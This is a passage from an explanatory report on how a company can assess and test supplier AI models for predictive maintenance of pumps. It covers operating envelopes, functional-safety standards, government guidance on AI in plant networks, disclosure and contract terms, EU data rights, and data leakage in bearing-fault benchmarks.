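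| Combinations | Full speed only when the water is above 20 °C | The model may raise alerts only |
| Faults | Bearing wear and fouling | Inspectors look for every other fault |

The last row is easy to leave out. A model can run in familiar conditions on familiar equipment and still be unable to identify a particular fault. The Salem diagnostic models, for example, had no label for a failing bearing.

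The third column should include options short of switching the model off. Reducing the model's authority by a step or two is often safer, provided that staff know the alerts have become less reliable. If the company has cut its inspections because it relies on those alerts, switching them off leaves nobody looking for faults. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to set thresholds for returning to systems without AI, and to include ways of bypassing or replacing the AI in their safety and incident plans.

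TR 5469 gives criteria for checking whether test data support an envelope like this. Every hazardous scenario from the risk analysis needs enough data, and the data must be diverse enough to cover the scenario's reasonable variations. For a bearing fault, that means examples from both pump types, in winter and summer, at several speeds and from more than a few pumps. The results must also be stable under small variations that a person would consider the same case. Some faults at Salem occurred only once in more than a decade, so a company's records may be unable to support approval for those faults.

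#### Combinations that separate ranges miss

Suppose the training data include river water from 2 to 26 °C and pump speeds from 50% to 100%. Both ranges look well covered. But the operators always ran the pumps at full speed in summer, when the plant needed the most cooling, so the records contain only these combinations:

| River water | Low speed | Medium speed | Full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | Seen | Seen | Seen |
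| Mild | Seen | Seen | Seen |
| Warm | Never | Never | Seen |

A check of each variable separately would accept all nine cells, including the two that are untested. The company creates the conditions in those two cells when it lets the model slow pumps in summer. Giving a model more authority can therefore take it outside its training data even if the weather, the pumps and the sensors stay the same.

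Combinatorial coverage measures this kind of gap. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as the proportion of valid combinations of $t$ values that appear in a data set, where "valid" excludes combinations that cannot occur. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) notes that continuous readings have to be grouped into bands before coverage is measured. In the example above, $t$ is 2 and the training data cover seven of nine pairs, or 78%.

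For approval, it is more useful to compare the training data with the conditions of use. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) employs a measure called set difference combinatorial coverage. If $D_L^t$ is the set of combinations in the labelled training data and $D_U^t$ is the set in a second collection, here the readings from use, the measure is

$$\frac{|D_U^t \setminus D_L^t|}{|D_U^t|}.$$

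The numerator is the number of combinations that occur in use but not in training. If all nine pairs occur next summer, the result is 2/9, or about 22%. The company can compute this for a new site before it switches the model on, if the supplier discloses which combinations the training data contain.

Engineers cannot cover every combination of conditions. Ten variables with three bands each give 405 possible pairs, 3,240 triples and 59,049 combinations of all ten. Pairs are manageable and triples may be, but engineers have to decide which larger combinations matter physically. A single record is enough to mark a combination as "seen", even if the model got that record wrong, so high coverage is a reason to start testing in those conditions and should not count as a test result.

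#### Checking the envelope in use

A person or a monitoring system has to detect when a pump leaves the envelope. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) put an "input guard" in front of their model to check the format, range and integrity of incoming data. A separate monitor tracks the inputs and the model's internal processes and reports to a human supervisor, who can override the output.

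A range check would not catch the sensor fault in the third row of the FMEA. If the new version reads two degrees low, a bearing at 72 °C appears as 70 °C, and both values are plausible. The guard and the model use the same sensor, so the error affects both. The company should therefore take the sensor version from the maintenance record rather than infer it from the readings. This works only if technicians must update the record before the model regains control.

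### Classing a model by its role in safety

Models whose failure could hurt people need more than an envelope. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a protective system working correctly, and IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for it. TR 5469 helps engineers decide how far such standards can apply to AI. It classifies each use of AI by its role in the safety function and by how far existing methods can assure it.

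The role has six usage levels. For example, suppose one of the company's pumps cools a chemical reactor, and a separate trip shuts the reactor down if it overheats.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, where it can make automated decisions | The model decides when to trip the reactor |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, without automated decisions | The model checks the trip's sensors for faults |
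| B1 | Used only in development, where automated decisions by the resulting function are possible | Engineers use the model to generate the trip's decision rule |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | The model helps engineers find old records for their tests |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | The model slows the pump, so the trip has to act more often |
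| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | The model forecasts spare-part orders from copied data |

These levels measure something different from the US nuclear regulator's autonomy levels. A model with full control of a pump could be at level D if nothing safety-related depends on the pump. If engineers rely on a model's output to judge whether the trip works, that model could be at A2 even if it never acts by itself.

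The second scale has three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology, which may include a simple linear function, using existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. No known set of methods would do this for Class III. One product can contain more than one class. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

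The requirements depend on both scales. At levels A1 to C, Class I can follow existing concepts, Class II needs an additional set of requirements, and Class III has no accepted route. At level D, existing concepts suffice for every class. The report's example table allows a model to keep learning while in use only at level D. A supplier who wants to sell an opaque or continually updated model therefore has a strong incentive to call it level D.

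That label can be debatable, as in the hydrogen paper. Flehmig and colleagues designed a model for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. It estimates the size of a leak and forecasts how the gas will spread, while an independent conventional system shuts everything down if the gas reaches a flammable concentration. They class the model as level D because it cannot interfere with the shutdown system.

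The forecast, however, is meant to let operators act early and avoid an emergency shutdown. That reduces how often the shutdown system has to act, and TR 5469 gives a change in this demand rate as its example of level C. The design also lets the model and the shutdown system share inputs, so one faulty hydrogen sensor could give both a wrong reading. The separation is still valuable, because a wrong forecast cannot stop the valves from closing. But level C seems the better fit, and it would require the designers to establish the model's technology class.

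The pump company faces the same choice at its reactor. For a model that only recommends repairs for the cooling pump, level C is a more cautious classification than level D, because the model's advice could delay a repair, and the trip would have to act if the pump then failed. Level D is reasonable if the company can show that the recommendations have no such effect.

### The unfinished successor

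TR 5469 is guidance and sets no requirements that a supplier could certify a product against. ISO and IEC, the international bodies that published it, are preparing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, says this is because existing functional safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt.

The specification has three parts. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* contains the requirements. ISO and IEC registered it as a project in May 2024. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for the project, engineers are to use it with the functional safety standards for their field. DIN lists Part 2 as guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* gives worked examples, and the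 comment period on its committee draft closed on April 11, 2026.

In October 2026 Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft and wrote that no standard on the subject existed. If a supplier tells the pump company that its model complies with TS 22440, the company should ask which draft the supplier means and who checked the model against it.

In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the German sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described a dilemma that AI poses for safety engineers. Kindermann expected that an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain after an accident why they took the risk, but that someday an engineer might have to explain why they had not used it. According to Kindermann, some say that day will never come, while others say it has already passed,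 perhaps for applications simpler than self-driving cars.

Kindermann also mentioned a view that regulation should be light below SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. These levels limit how often a protective function may fail dangerously. Kindermann was wary of this view, having seen people feed data into a system and "cheer if it showed nice behaviour". Even below SIL 1, Kindermann wanted managed requirements, version control and solid proof that the concept works.

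### Where the model sits in the plant network

While that work continues, the most detailed advice from governments for plant owners is the guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published with seven partner agencies on December 3, 2025. It is voluntary and does not override any legal duty. The agencies use the Purdue model, a common way of dividing a plant's computers into layers, to show where AI might run:

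| Layer | What is there | The agencies' examples of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | A source of training data |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to operators |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site, including stored readings | Predictive maintenance and advice to operators |
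| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Workflow and data analysis, including by AI agents and large language models |

The pump model would start at layer 3, reading stored data and advising people. The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the plant network without giving the AI system lasting access back into it. A model that stops pumps needs a path back in, to the controllers at layer 1. Both the model's mistakes and an attacker could reach the machines through that path, so the company should require a new approval for this change even if the supplier has not altered the model.

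Where AI updates the control logic, the agencies recommend points at which a person can intervene, triggered by safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or a change in the machine's state. For approval, the company at least has to name the person who will intervene and confirm that that person would have time to do it.

Their worked example is less careful than their general advice. In it, an owner wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%. The only risk listed for a wrong prediction is that the owner might replace equipment too early. An FMEA would also have listed the opposite error, a generator that fails without warning.

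The agencies are firmer about large language models, which generate text and increasingly drive software agents. They write that AI such as these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", where OT stands for operational technology, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information. The same guidance does not rule out other uses, and lists optimising maintenance schedules among the tasks language models can help with.

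Those two uses can be hard to tell apart. The agencies define safety as physical safety, so a language model that moves a routine pump service from Tuesday to Thursday is probably not making a safety decision. The same model does make a safety decision if it postpones the yearly test of the reactor's trip because the crew is busy. The company would have to keep such tests out of any schedule the model can change.

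## Judging a model when its data and code are private

To write an operating envelope, a company needs information that often belongs to the supplier. The pump company can list its own motors and water temperatures, but only the supplier knows which motors and temperatures the training data covered. Regulators and outside researchers usually know even less, because the owner keeps the service records private and the supplier does the same with the code.

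Without the failure rate, a buyer cannot work out how many alerts will be right. Engineers who don't know what a sensor measures cannot judge whether explanations of the model's output make physical sense. If the supplier keeps its training sites secret, the buyer cannot compare them with its own sites. If the supplier changes the software without notice, the buyer may compare results from different months without knowing that different models produced them.

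### Scania's partial release

Scania, the Swedish truck maker, has published more than most manufacturers. *SCANIA Component X dataset* (Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) describes sensor readings and repair records for one engine part, which Scania will not name. The training set covers 23,550 trucks, of which 2,272 had the part repaired. Another 10,091 trucks are for validation and testing. The readings come from 14 variables, some of which are running counters and the rest histograms. A histogram might record how far a truck has driven in each band of outside temperature.

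Scania removed the variables' names, replaced dates with relative time steps, rescaled some readings and perturbed the repair rates. Kharazian and colleagues write that these changes did not harm predictive accuracy, but they give no figures, and only someone with the original data could check. The training set seems to show that 9.6% of the parts failed, but nobody outside Scania can use that as a failure rate. Kharazian and colleagues give protecting the failure rate as one reason for manufacturers' secrecy.

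The records also count a part as failed if a workshop replaced it or marked it as repaired, and as healthy otherwise. A sound part that a mechanic replaces as a precaution is therefore labelled as failed, while a worn part that nobody notices is labelled as healthy. A model trained on these labels learns partly how the part wears and partly what mechanics do.

Scania receives records only from its own network and official workshops, so it limited the released data to trucks with a complete service history. Trucks that went to independent garages are missing, and they may well be older or more heavily used. A model could do well on every truck in the released data and still do badly on the missing ones.

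| Question | Can an outsider answer it from the release? |
|---|---|
| Which of two methods predicts these repairs at lower cost? | Yes, using costs that Scania's experts set |
| Does a method work on other trucks from the same release? | Yes |
| How often does Component X fail? | No, because Scania perturbed the repair rates |
| Do predictions get worse in winter? | No, because the data have no calendar dates |
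| Does the model that Scania itself uses work? | No, because Scania released data and no model |

#### What outsiders found in the data

Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, trained models to estimate how soon each truck would need the component repaired. Under Scania's scoring, sending a healthy truck to the workshop adds 7 to 10 penalty points, while missing a failing part or flagging it too late adds 200 to 500. Their chosen model scored 37,733 points on the test trucks, lower than the previous best of 39,123.

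That model flagged 3,147 of the 4,903 healthy trucks and 128 of the 142 that were approaching a repair, so about one flag in 26 was right. Dimidov and colleagues acknowledge that so many false alarms turn the method into a kind of preventive maintenance, in which trucks go in for checks whether or not they need them.

The released costs also let anyone compare a model with a simple baseline, without knowing what Component X is. A program that flagged every test truck as about to fail would score 49,671. One of the earlier published models that Dimidov and colleagues list has exactly that score. Their own model's score is 24% lower, which is a real saving but a smaller one than "state of the art" suggests.

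Outsiders cannot interpret some of the other results. The model's most important input was how long the truck had been using the part, and long use pushed the prediction towards "healthy". This looks backwards for a part that wears out. Weak parts may fail early and leave the sturdy ones running, or the pattern may come from how Scania chose the trucks. An engineer who knew the part could probably tell which explanation is right.

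Dimidov and colleagues also found counters that suddenly fell, although a running total should only rise. Kharazian and colleagues had warned that software updates can reset the counters and that Scania's clean-up might not catch every case. Dimidov's team corrected the lasting drops by adding the lost amount back to later readings. The team also suspected false upward jumps, but could not distinguish them from heavy use. With the dates of the software updates, Scania could check both the drops and the upward jumps directly.

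### An audit of electric-car batteries

The Scania release lets outsiders test their own models on a company's data. In *Battery health reporting fails independent validation across manufacturers*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead tested numbers produced by companies' own secret software. An electric car reports its battery's state of health, the percentage of its original capacity that remains. The manufacturer typically promises to repair or replace a battery that falls below 70% to 80%, and uses its own calculation to decide whether that has happened. The software may use an ordinary formula rather than a learned model, but the audit is useful here because its method works in either case.

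The study followed 1,114 cars and light commercial vehicles in South Korea for 375 days, almost all of them Hyundai, Kia, Genesis, Audi or Volkswagen models. A device in each vehicle's diagnostic port recorded voltage, current and temperature about once a second. From slow charging sessions, the team calculated how much charge the battery accepted while its cells rose from one fixed voltage to another, for example from 3.60 to 3.72 volts:

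$$\Delta Q = \int_{t_1}^{t_2} I(t)\,dt$$

Here $I$ is the current, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the times when the cells reach the two voltages. A battery that has lost capacity accepts less charge over the same step. The team used only sessions with fairly steady current and temperatures between 10 and 35 °C, discarded the first and last three minutes, and required at least two sessions per vehicle.

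#### How good the measurement is

If $\Delta Q$ reflects capacity, the ratio of $\Delta Q$ between two cars should be the same whichever voltage step the team uses. Across four steps, the ratio for a typical pair varied by 4.3% to 7.1%, depending on the platform (the set of models that share a battery design). The team also compared the ranking of cars from the narrow step with the ranking from a much wider step, which stood in for a full capacity test. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The rankings agreed well on the 192-cell Hyundai and Kia platform, with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation was 0.75 for the commercial vehicles and 0.52 for the Niro and Kona. It was 0.38 for the 180-cell Ioniq 5, with only ten cars, which Park and colleagues record as a failure and attribute to how little those cars differed.

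The team then aged an Ioniq 5 cell in a laboratory until it had lost about 90% of its capacity. Partial charge tracked full capacity with a correlation above 0.80 for all 60 voltage ranges they tried. This supports the physics behind the method, but following one cell to near-total failure is much easier than ranking cars whose batteries differ by a few per cent. The wide-step comparison has another weakness. Both measurements came from the car's own sensors, so although the audit is independent of the manufacturer's health algorithm, it would share any error in the current sensor.

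#### What the cars reported

The table gives the rank correlation between measured charge and reported health, first under the strict charging conditions and then for every vehicle with both numbers.

| Platform | Strict conditions | 95% interval | All vehicles with both numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai, Kia and Genesis, 192 cells | 0.10 (39 cars) | −0.22 to 0.41 | 0.02 (180 cars) |
| Niro and Kona | 0.17 (23 cars) | −0.26 to 0.54 | 0.25 (61 cars) |
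| Porter and Bongo commercial vehicles | 0.24 (28 vehicles) | −0.14 to 0.56 | 0.43 (81 vehicles) |
| Ioniq 5, 180 cells | 0.62 (19 cars) | 0.23 to 0.84 | −0.18 (63 cars) |
| Audi and Volkswagen | No reading available | | No reading available |

The 382 Audis and Volkswagens probably calculate state of health internally, but they do not make it available through the diagnostic port.

The 192-cell platform provides the strongest evidence against the readings, because the measurement passed its check there, the larger sample has 180 cars, and the correlation is close to zero. The evidence from the other platforms is less clear. Park and colleagues call the commercial vehicles' indicator "effectively non-functional", and most of these vehicles do report close to 100%. But across all 81 vehicles, those that accepted more charge also tended to report better health. The Ioniq 5 result changes sign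 depending on which cars are included, so it is very weak evidence either way.

Measurement error accounts for some of the disagreement, but a correlation of 0.02 is far too low for it to be the whole explanation. Repeated measurements of the same car varied by 5% to 7%, while the spread between cars on the 192-cell platform was only 6.2%. If each car's figure averages two sessions with an error of 6% each, even a perfect health reading would have a correlation of only about 0.7 with it. Park and colleagues suggest requiring that same minimum correlation before manufacturers' readings can support a warranty.

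The audit also reports capacity gaps of 12% to 25% between the top and bottom quarters of cars on a platform. Park and colleagues describe these quarters as usage groups, but each gap is roughly two and a half to three times the standard deviation between cars, about what sorting by measured charge would produce. Sorting that way counts measurement error as a difference in health, so the true gaps are probably smaller. Among 371 cars that reported at least 95% health, measured capacity ranged from 71% to 142% of a near-new reference. A battery does not gain 42% in capacity as it ages, so part of that range must come from measurement error or from mixing different batteries.

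Three of the six authors, including the one who conceived the study and wrote the paper, are affiliated with Betterwhy, whose battery-monitoring service supplied the data. Such a company benefits if drivers distrust the dashboard. The authors state that the affiliation did not affect the work, and they published their code and a summary for each vehicle so others can repeat the statistics. They withhold the raw data, which contain vehicle identifiers and driving patterns, but offer de-identified session-level data on request. The owners had chosen to pay for monitoring, so they may not be typical drivers. No reply from the manufacturers or other researchers had surfaced by early December 2026.

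Somebody could repeat the test against a better reference. *Public Battery Field Data* (Masse, 2026) catalogues 37 public releases of data from batteries in use, and a few include capacity tests on home storage systems or yearly full-power tests on a grid battery. Public data need checking, however, because four releases contain a different number of batteries or cells from the accompanying paper, and one has 3 vehicles where the paper has 133. Two releases label vehicles "abnormal" without describing what was wrong with them.

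### Checking the pumps without the supplier's model

The pump company can use the same approach by finding a physical quantity that depends on the machine's health and measuring it without the supplier's model. For wear inside a pump, one candidate is the efficiency of the pump and motor together:

$$\eta = \frac{9.81 \times Q \times H}{P}$$

$Q$ is the flow in cubic metres a second, $H$ is the height in metres to which the pump could lift the water, and $P$ is the motor's electrical power in kilowatts. A pump that moves one cubic metre a second with $H$ at 10 metres while drawing 131 kilowatts is 75% efficient. If it later draws 144 kilowatts for the same work, its efficiency has fallen to 68%. If the model still rates that pump as new, the rating conflicts with the measurements and the company has reason to investigate.

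A technician should take these measurements with portable meters, because a faulty built-in sensor could distort both the model's output and the check. Measuring one pump several times on the same day shows how much the result varies by chance. The company should also include randomly chosen pumps that the model classifies as healthy, since checking only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but no missed faults. It should decide beforehand how large a disagreement matters, so that nobody can dismiss an unwelcome result.

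Each check covers only some faults. A bearing can be close to seizing with little effect on the pump's efficiency, so the company might check the model's bearing predictions against what technicians find when they open pumps at scheduled overhauls.

A commercial "independent" test may rely on data from the system it checks. AVILOO (2026), an Austrian company that tests used electric cars, says every figure in its battery report comes from its own physical measurement. In the same announcement, it says its quick test calculates battery health with trained models. According to EVs & Beyond, those models use the car's own reporting as one input. The test may still be accurate, but it replaces one private model with another, and an error in the car's reporting could affect both.

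### Terms to put in the contract

Some facts can come only from the supplier, and a buyer has the most influence before signing the contract. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plant owners to negotiate for explicit details of any AI features, including where the models run. They also want suppliers to tell customers when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The table combines several of their recommendations with two terms the pump company should add, covering the training range and test access.

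| Term | What the pump company gains | How the supplier can protect its secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Training range | It can compare its pumps, water temperatures and faults with those in the training data | Give counts and ranges without naming customers |
| Notice of new versions | It can retest before the new version controls a pump | Describe changes in behaviour and keep the code private |
| Notice of known errors | It can look for the same error on its own pumps | Describe the conditions without naming the site |
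| Logs of inputs and outputs, with times | It can reconstruct why a pump stopped | Record the model's answers but none of its internal calculations |
| A switch to disable the model | It can return to fixed alarm limits at once | The switch reveals nothing |
| Test access | It can run the model on pumps that it has already checked | Keep the model on a locked computer or the supplier's server |

The description of the training range needs to be specific, because "trained on thousands of pumps" could mean one pump type at two sites in winter. The company should ask how many sites and how many pumps of each type the data include, which combinations of speed and water temperature they cover, and how many separate examples of each fault they contain. It should also ask what counted as a fault, because Component X shows how much that definition can matter.

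Version notices should cover sensor software too, since an update that resets a counter can affect a model the supplier hasn't changed. Similarly, a car's reported battery health can jump after a software update or a full charge, according to Used EV Battery Health's consumer guide *EV battery calibration and balancing* (2026). If each log entry records the versions in use, an engineer can check whether a jump coincides with an update.

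The agencies recommend that the operator control when AI features are on or off. They also suggest asking whether the product can run on the owner's premises without a constant connection to the supplier. A model that runs only on the supplier's servers is harder to keep at an approved version, and the pumps would need a fallback if the connection failed.

For a fair test, the company should keep the inspection results to itself until the model has produced its outputs. The supplier might worry that the company will collect enough outputs to train a copy, so the contract can limit the number of tests and forbid using the outputs for training. A third party could also run the test under a confidentiality agreement, but the company would then have to trust the third party's account.

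#### The supplier's case for confidentiality

Suppliers have good reasons to resist some of these demands. A supplier that trained its model on data from another customer's pumps may have promised not to reveal where the pumps are. Kharazian and colleagues list such confidentiality agreements among manufacturers' reasons for secrecy. A supplier's technical files may also contain network diagrams and safety information, which CISA and ASD's ACSC urge owners to protect because attackers value them.

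A published failure rate can mislead as well. Pumps that move gritty river water will fail more often than identical pumps in a clean basin, and a competitor could advertise the higher rate as a sign of poor quality. Companies do fight over such comparisons, as Motive and Samsara have.

The arguments for secrecy are strongest for the code, the raw training data and other customers' records, and much weaker for the model's results on the buyer's own pumps, which reveal nothing about other customers' pumps. If the supplier won't share even those results, the buyer can keep the model limited to raising alerts and continue its scheduled inspections, so that people still have a chance to catch what the model misses.

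### What European law gives the user

In the European Union, owners of connected machines can get some data without having to negotiate for it. The Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025 (Simmons & Simmons, *Regulating Data*, 2026), requires companies that collect data from connected products and related services to provide it to the user (Hogan Lovells, *EU Digital Omnibus and Data Act*). If a pump's maker collects readings from its built-in sensors, the company using the pump can therefore ask for them.

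The right covers readings much better than it covers models. The Act's recitals exclude information that a company infers from the data with proprietary algorithms. The pump company could expect to receive vibration and temperature readings, but probably not the model's internal workings or the other customers' data used to train it. Readings can still be enough for an independent check, since the battery audit relied mainly on voltage and current.

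The EU's Battery Regulation goes further. Since August 2024 it has required the management systems of electric-vehicle batteries and stationary storage to hold data for determining state of health, and it gives the battery's purchaser read-only access. Park and colleagues write that the regulation requires transparency about state of health from 2027. They argue that manufacturers should also have to show that the reported value agrees with an independent measurement. The cars they studied were in South Korea, so the missing Audi and Volkswagen readings are not evidence that anyone broke EU law.

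Under the EU Data Act, a company can refuse access to data in exceptional cases, if it can show that disclosing a trade secret is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a stronger right to refuse. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, the stronger right would apply where disclosure could expose trade secrets to organisations connected to countries with weak legal protection.

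The member states agreed their position on the wider package on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position includes protection for trade secrets (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The Council still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the changes were not yet law. The pump company would do better to write its access to the readings into the supply contract, because a later change to the Act would not by itself remove a right the supplier had agreed to.

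## Testing on machines and sites the model has never seen

Once the pump company can run the supplier's model on its own readings, it has to choose readings that test the model fairly. The supplier trained the model on some of the company's pumps. If the test uses those same pumps, a high score may show only that the model fits those particular pumps. Researchers call this problem data leakage, which means that the training and test data share information that inflates the score.

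Some leaks are easy to spot. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) mentions medical models that predicted sepsis partly from the antibiotics a patient was already taking. A pump model would have the same flaw if one of its inputs recorded whether a crew had ordered a new bearing. The paper also cites a survey that counted at least 294 papers affected by leaks in 17 scientific fields. The paper itself studies a leak in bearing diagnosis that is much harder to notice.

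### How a model learns the bearing instead of the fault

A rolling bearing carries a shaft on balls or rollers that run between an inner and an outer ring. When a ball passes over a damaged spot, it causes a small shock that a vibration sensor on the housing can detect. Researchers often test diagnostic models on public recordings from Case Western Reserve University. Staff there cut small pits into bearings with electrical discharges, fitted the bearings to a motor, and recorded about ten seconds of vibration at each of four loads.

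Researchers usually cut each recording into short segments and divide these between training and testing. There are three common ways to do it.

| Split | What goes into the test set | What the model has already seen |
|---|---|---|
| By segment | Some segments from every recording | Other segments of the same recording |
| By operating condition | All recordings at one load | The same bearings at other loads |
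| By bearing | All recordings of certain bearings | Nothing from those bearings |

Splitting by condition tests a model at a new load, but on the same bearings it was trained on. A bearing may keep a recognisable vibration pattern at every load because of how it was made and mounted. Each damaged bearing in the Case Western data has one type of fault, so a model can identify the fault by recognising the bearing. This would be a fair test if the model were going to be used on the same damaged bearing at a different load, but in a plant, a crew scraps the damaged bearing and the next fault appears in a different one.

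Vieira and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism with simulated data. They gave each of 48 imaginary bearings three measurements that depended on whether it was faulty and one that merely identified it. A fault shifted its measurements by 1.5 times the random noise, while the identifying measurement stood out by 8 times the noise. A classifier that relies only on the fault measurements cannot be right more often than

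$$\Phi\left(\frac{1.5\sqrt{3}}{2}\right) \approx 90.3\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the test samples came from the training bearings, both types of classifier scored above this limit, which they could do only by recognising bearings. The leak also made the wrong classifier look better. Logistic regression won on familiar bearings, but a decision tree won on new ones once the training data included at least four bearings.

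### Changing only the test set

Several teams had already seen scores fall on real data when they trained and tested on different bearings. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) describes one such result by Hendriks and colleagues. Their neural networks were 95% accurate when they split the Case Western data by load, but 53% accurate when they split it by fault size, which also puts different damaged bearings in the training and test sets. In *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, Wheat and colleagues (2024) applied six common methods to two data sets and found that accuracy could drop by more than 40% depending on how they split the data.

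A model might also do worse in these comparisons because holding out bearings leaves fewer for training, so it learns from less varied data. Vieira and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the trained network fixed and changing only the test recordings.

They did this with data from Case Western, the University of Ottawa and Paderborn University. Their score is the area under the ROC curve, averaged over fault types. For each fault type, this area is the chance that the model ranks a random recording with the fault above a random one without it, so 50% is no better than guessing. Each cell below gives two scores, first for a network that used the raw vibration signal and then for one that used its frequency spectrum.

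| Test recordings | Ottawa | Paderborn | Case Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bearings | 92% / 75% | 53% / 53% | 66% / 62% |
| Training bearings in another condition | 94% / 81% | 86% / 92% | 99.9% / 100% |
| Training bearings, repeat recordings in the same condition | Not tested | 98% / 99.9% | Not tested |
| Unused parts of the training recordings | 99% / 90% | 98% / 100% | 99.8% / 99.9% |

The difference is clearest in the Paderborn column, where the same network was almost perfect on repeat recordings of familiar bearings but close to guessing on new ones. When the speed or load changed, it scored lower than on repeat recordings but still far higher than on new bearings.

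The other two columns are harder to interpret. At Case Western, the new bearings also had a different fault size from the training bearings, which may explain some of the drop. At Ottawa, splitting by condition raised the raw-signal score by only 2.4 points, less than the variation between the ten splits. One likely reason is that Ottawa recorded every bearing both before and after damage, so recognising a bearing does not reveal whether it is healthy. The familiar bearings also replaced only part of the test set.

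Some evidence does suggest that models can work well on bearings they have never seen. The team that published the Paderborn data reported 98.3% accuracy with what appears to be a strict split by bearing. Two later studies also reported strong results, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce them.

#### How many studies have the problem

Vieira and colleagues cite earlier reviews, which found that 40 of 41 studies published between 2008 and 2020 using the Case Western data had designs open to this bias. For later work, they cite Wheat and colleagues as finding rigorous splits in only six of 55 papers. Wheat and colleagues themselves identified ten of 55 studies using the Paderborn data as likely to be affected and six as handling the problem properly. Their count therefore does not show that the other 49 were wrong.

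Vieira and colleagues then checked 18 papers from 2025. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by condition, and one did not describe its split. All 18 reported results above 94%, and five reported 100%. The sample is small, and the team chose only ten of the papers at random, but the results suggest that the warnings had not changed common practice.

Case Western's recordings are also a weak test for false alarms because they include only one pair of healthy bearings. A study that uses them cannot measure how a model responds to a variety of healthy bearings. This matters because a pump model will monitor healthy bearings most of the time.

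Shared tests with fixed splits make it harder to leak data by accident. *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis* (Jachymczyk and Lalik, 2026) defines six such tests on the Case Western and Paderborn data, each with a fixed source of training data and a fixed target. Some were so easy that methods had little room to improve, while others remained hard. Neural networks often did best, but their ranking could depend on the random seed, so Jachymczyk and Lalik recommend repeating each run. They keep each recording on one side of the split, which prevents leakage between its segments, but two recordings of the same bearing could still end up on opposite sides unless the test also separates bearings.

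#### More bearings or more recordings

Vieira and colleagues also varied the number of training bearings while keeping the number of training samples about the same. On the Ottawa data, they raised the ratio of training bearings to test bearings from 1:4 to 4:1. The average score on new bearings rose with the number of training bearings, and the trend was the same on the Paderborn data.

A large data set can therefore contain little useful variety if it comes from only a few machines. The Paderborn subset has 1,360 recordings of 17 bearings, and the best model scored 80% on new bearings. Ottawa has only 60 recordings of 20 bearings, but the best model scored 93%. The comparison is rough, because the Ottawa bearings all ran at one speed and load, which makes the task easier.

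Vieira and colleagues point out that their Ottawa test sets had up to 240 segments, but these came from only 24 recordings of eight bearings. Segments from the same recording are so alike that a model tends to get them all right or all wrong.

### A test for the pump model

The company should hold out groups that match the ways it plans to use the model. Suppose its 1,000 pumps are spread evenly over 20 sites.

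| What to hold out | For the pumps | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Whole machines | Every reading from 100 randomly chosen pumps | Using the model on other pumps at the same sites |
| Whole sites | All 200 pumps at four sites | Using it at a newly bought site with similar equipment |
| Equipment versions | Every pump with motor type B | Using it on a motor it was not trained on |
| Later dates | The most recent full year | Using it next year, if conditions change no more than they did in the test year |

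Holding out machines at random is the easiest of these tests. Scania's random split of the Component X vehicles, for example, tests a model on unseen trucks but not on a new kind of truck. The tests can also be combined. Training on older data from 16 sites and testing on the latest year from the other four is the closest match to using the model at a site bought next year.

The company has to choose the groups of pumps before anyone prepares the data, because preparation can leak information about the test pumps into the model. This happens, for example, if the supplier rescales vibration by the highest value across all 1,000 pumps. The supplier should also set the alarm threshold and choose between versions of the model on a separate group of pumps, then run the final test once. If it adjusts the model after seeing the result, the test pumps are no longer unseen, and the company needs new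 ones to test it again.

When few sites have recorded any faults, holding out four sites can remove much of the fault data from training. The supplier can instead leave out one site, train on the other 19, test on the missing one and repeat this for every site. This uses all the data and gives 20 results, but it also produces 20 slightly different models, so it tests the supplier's training method rather than the exact model that will run the pumps. The company should then check the final model on pumps that were not in its training data.

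With a private model, a company may not know which of its pumps were in the training data. It should ask the supplier for a list, with dates.

#### The worst group and the simplest rival

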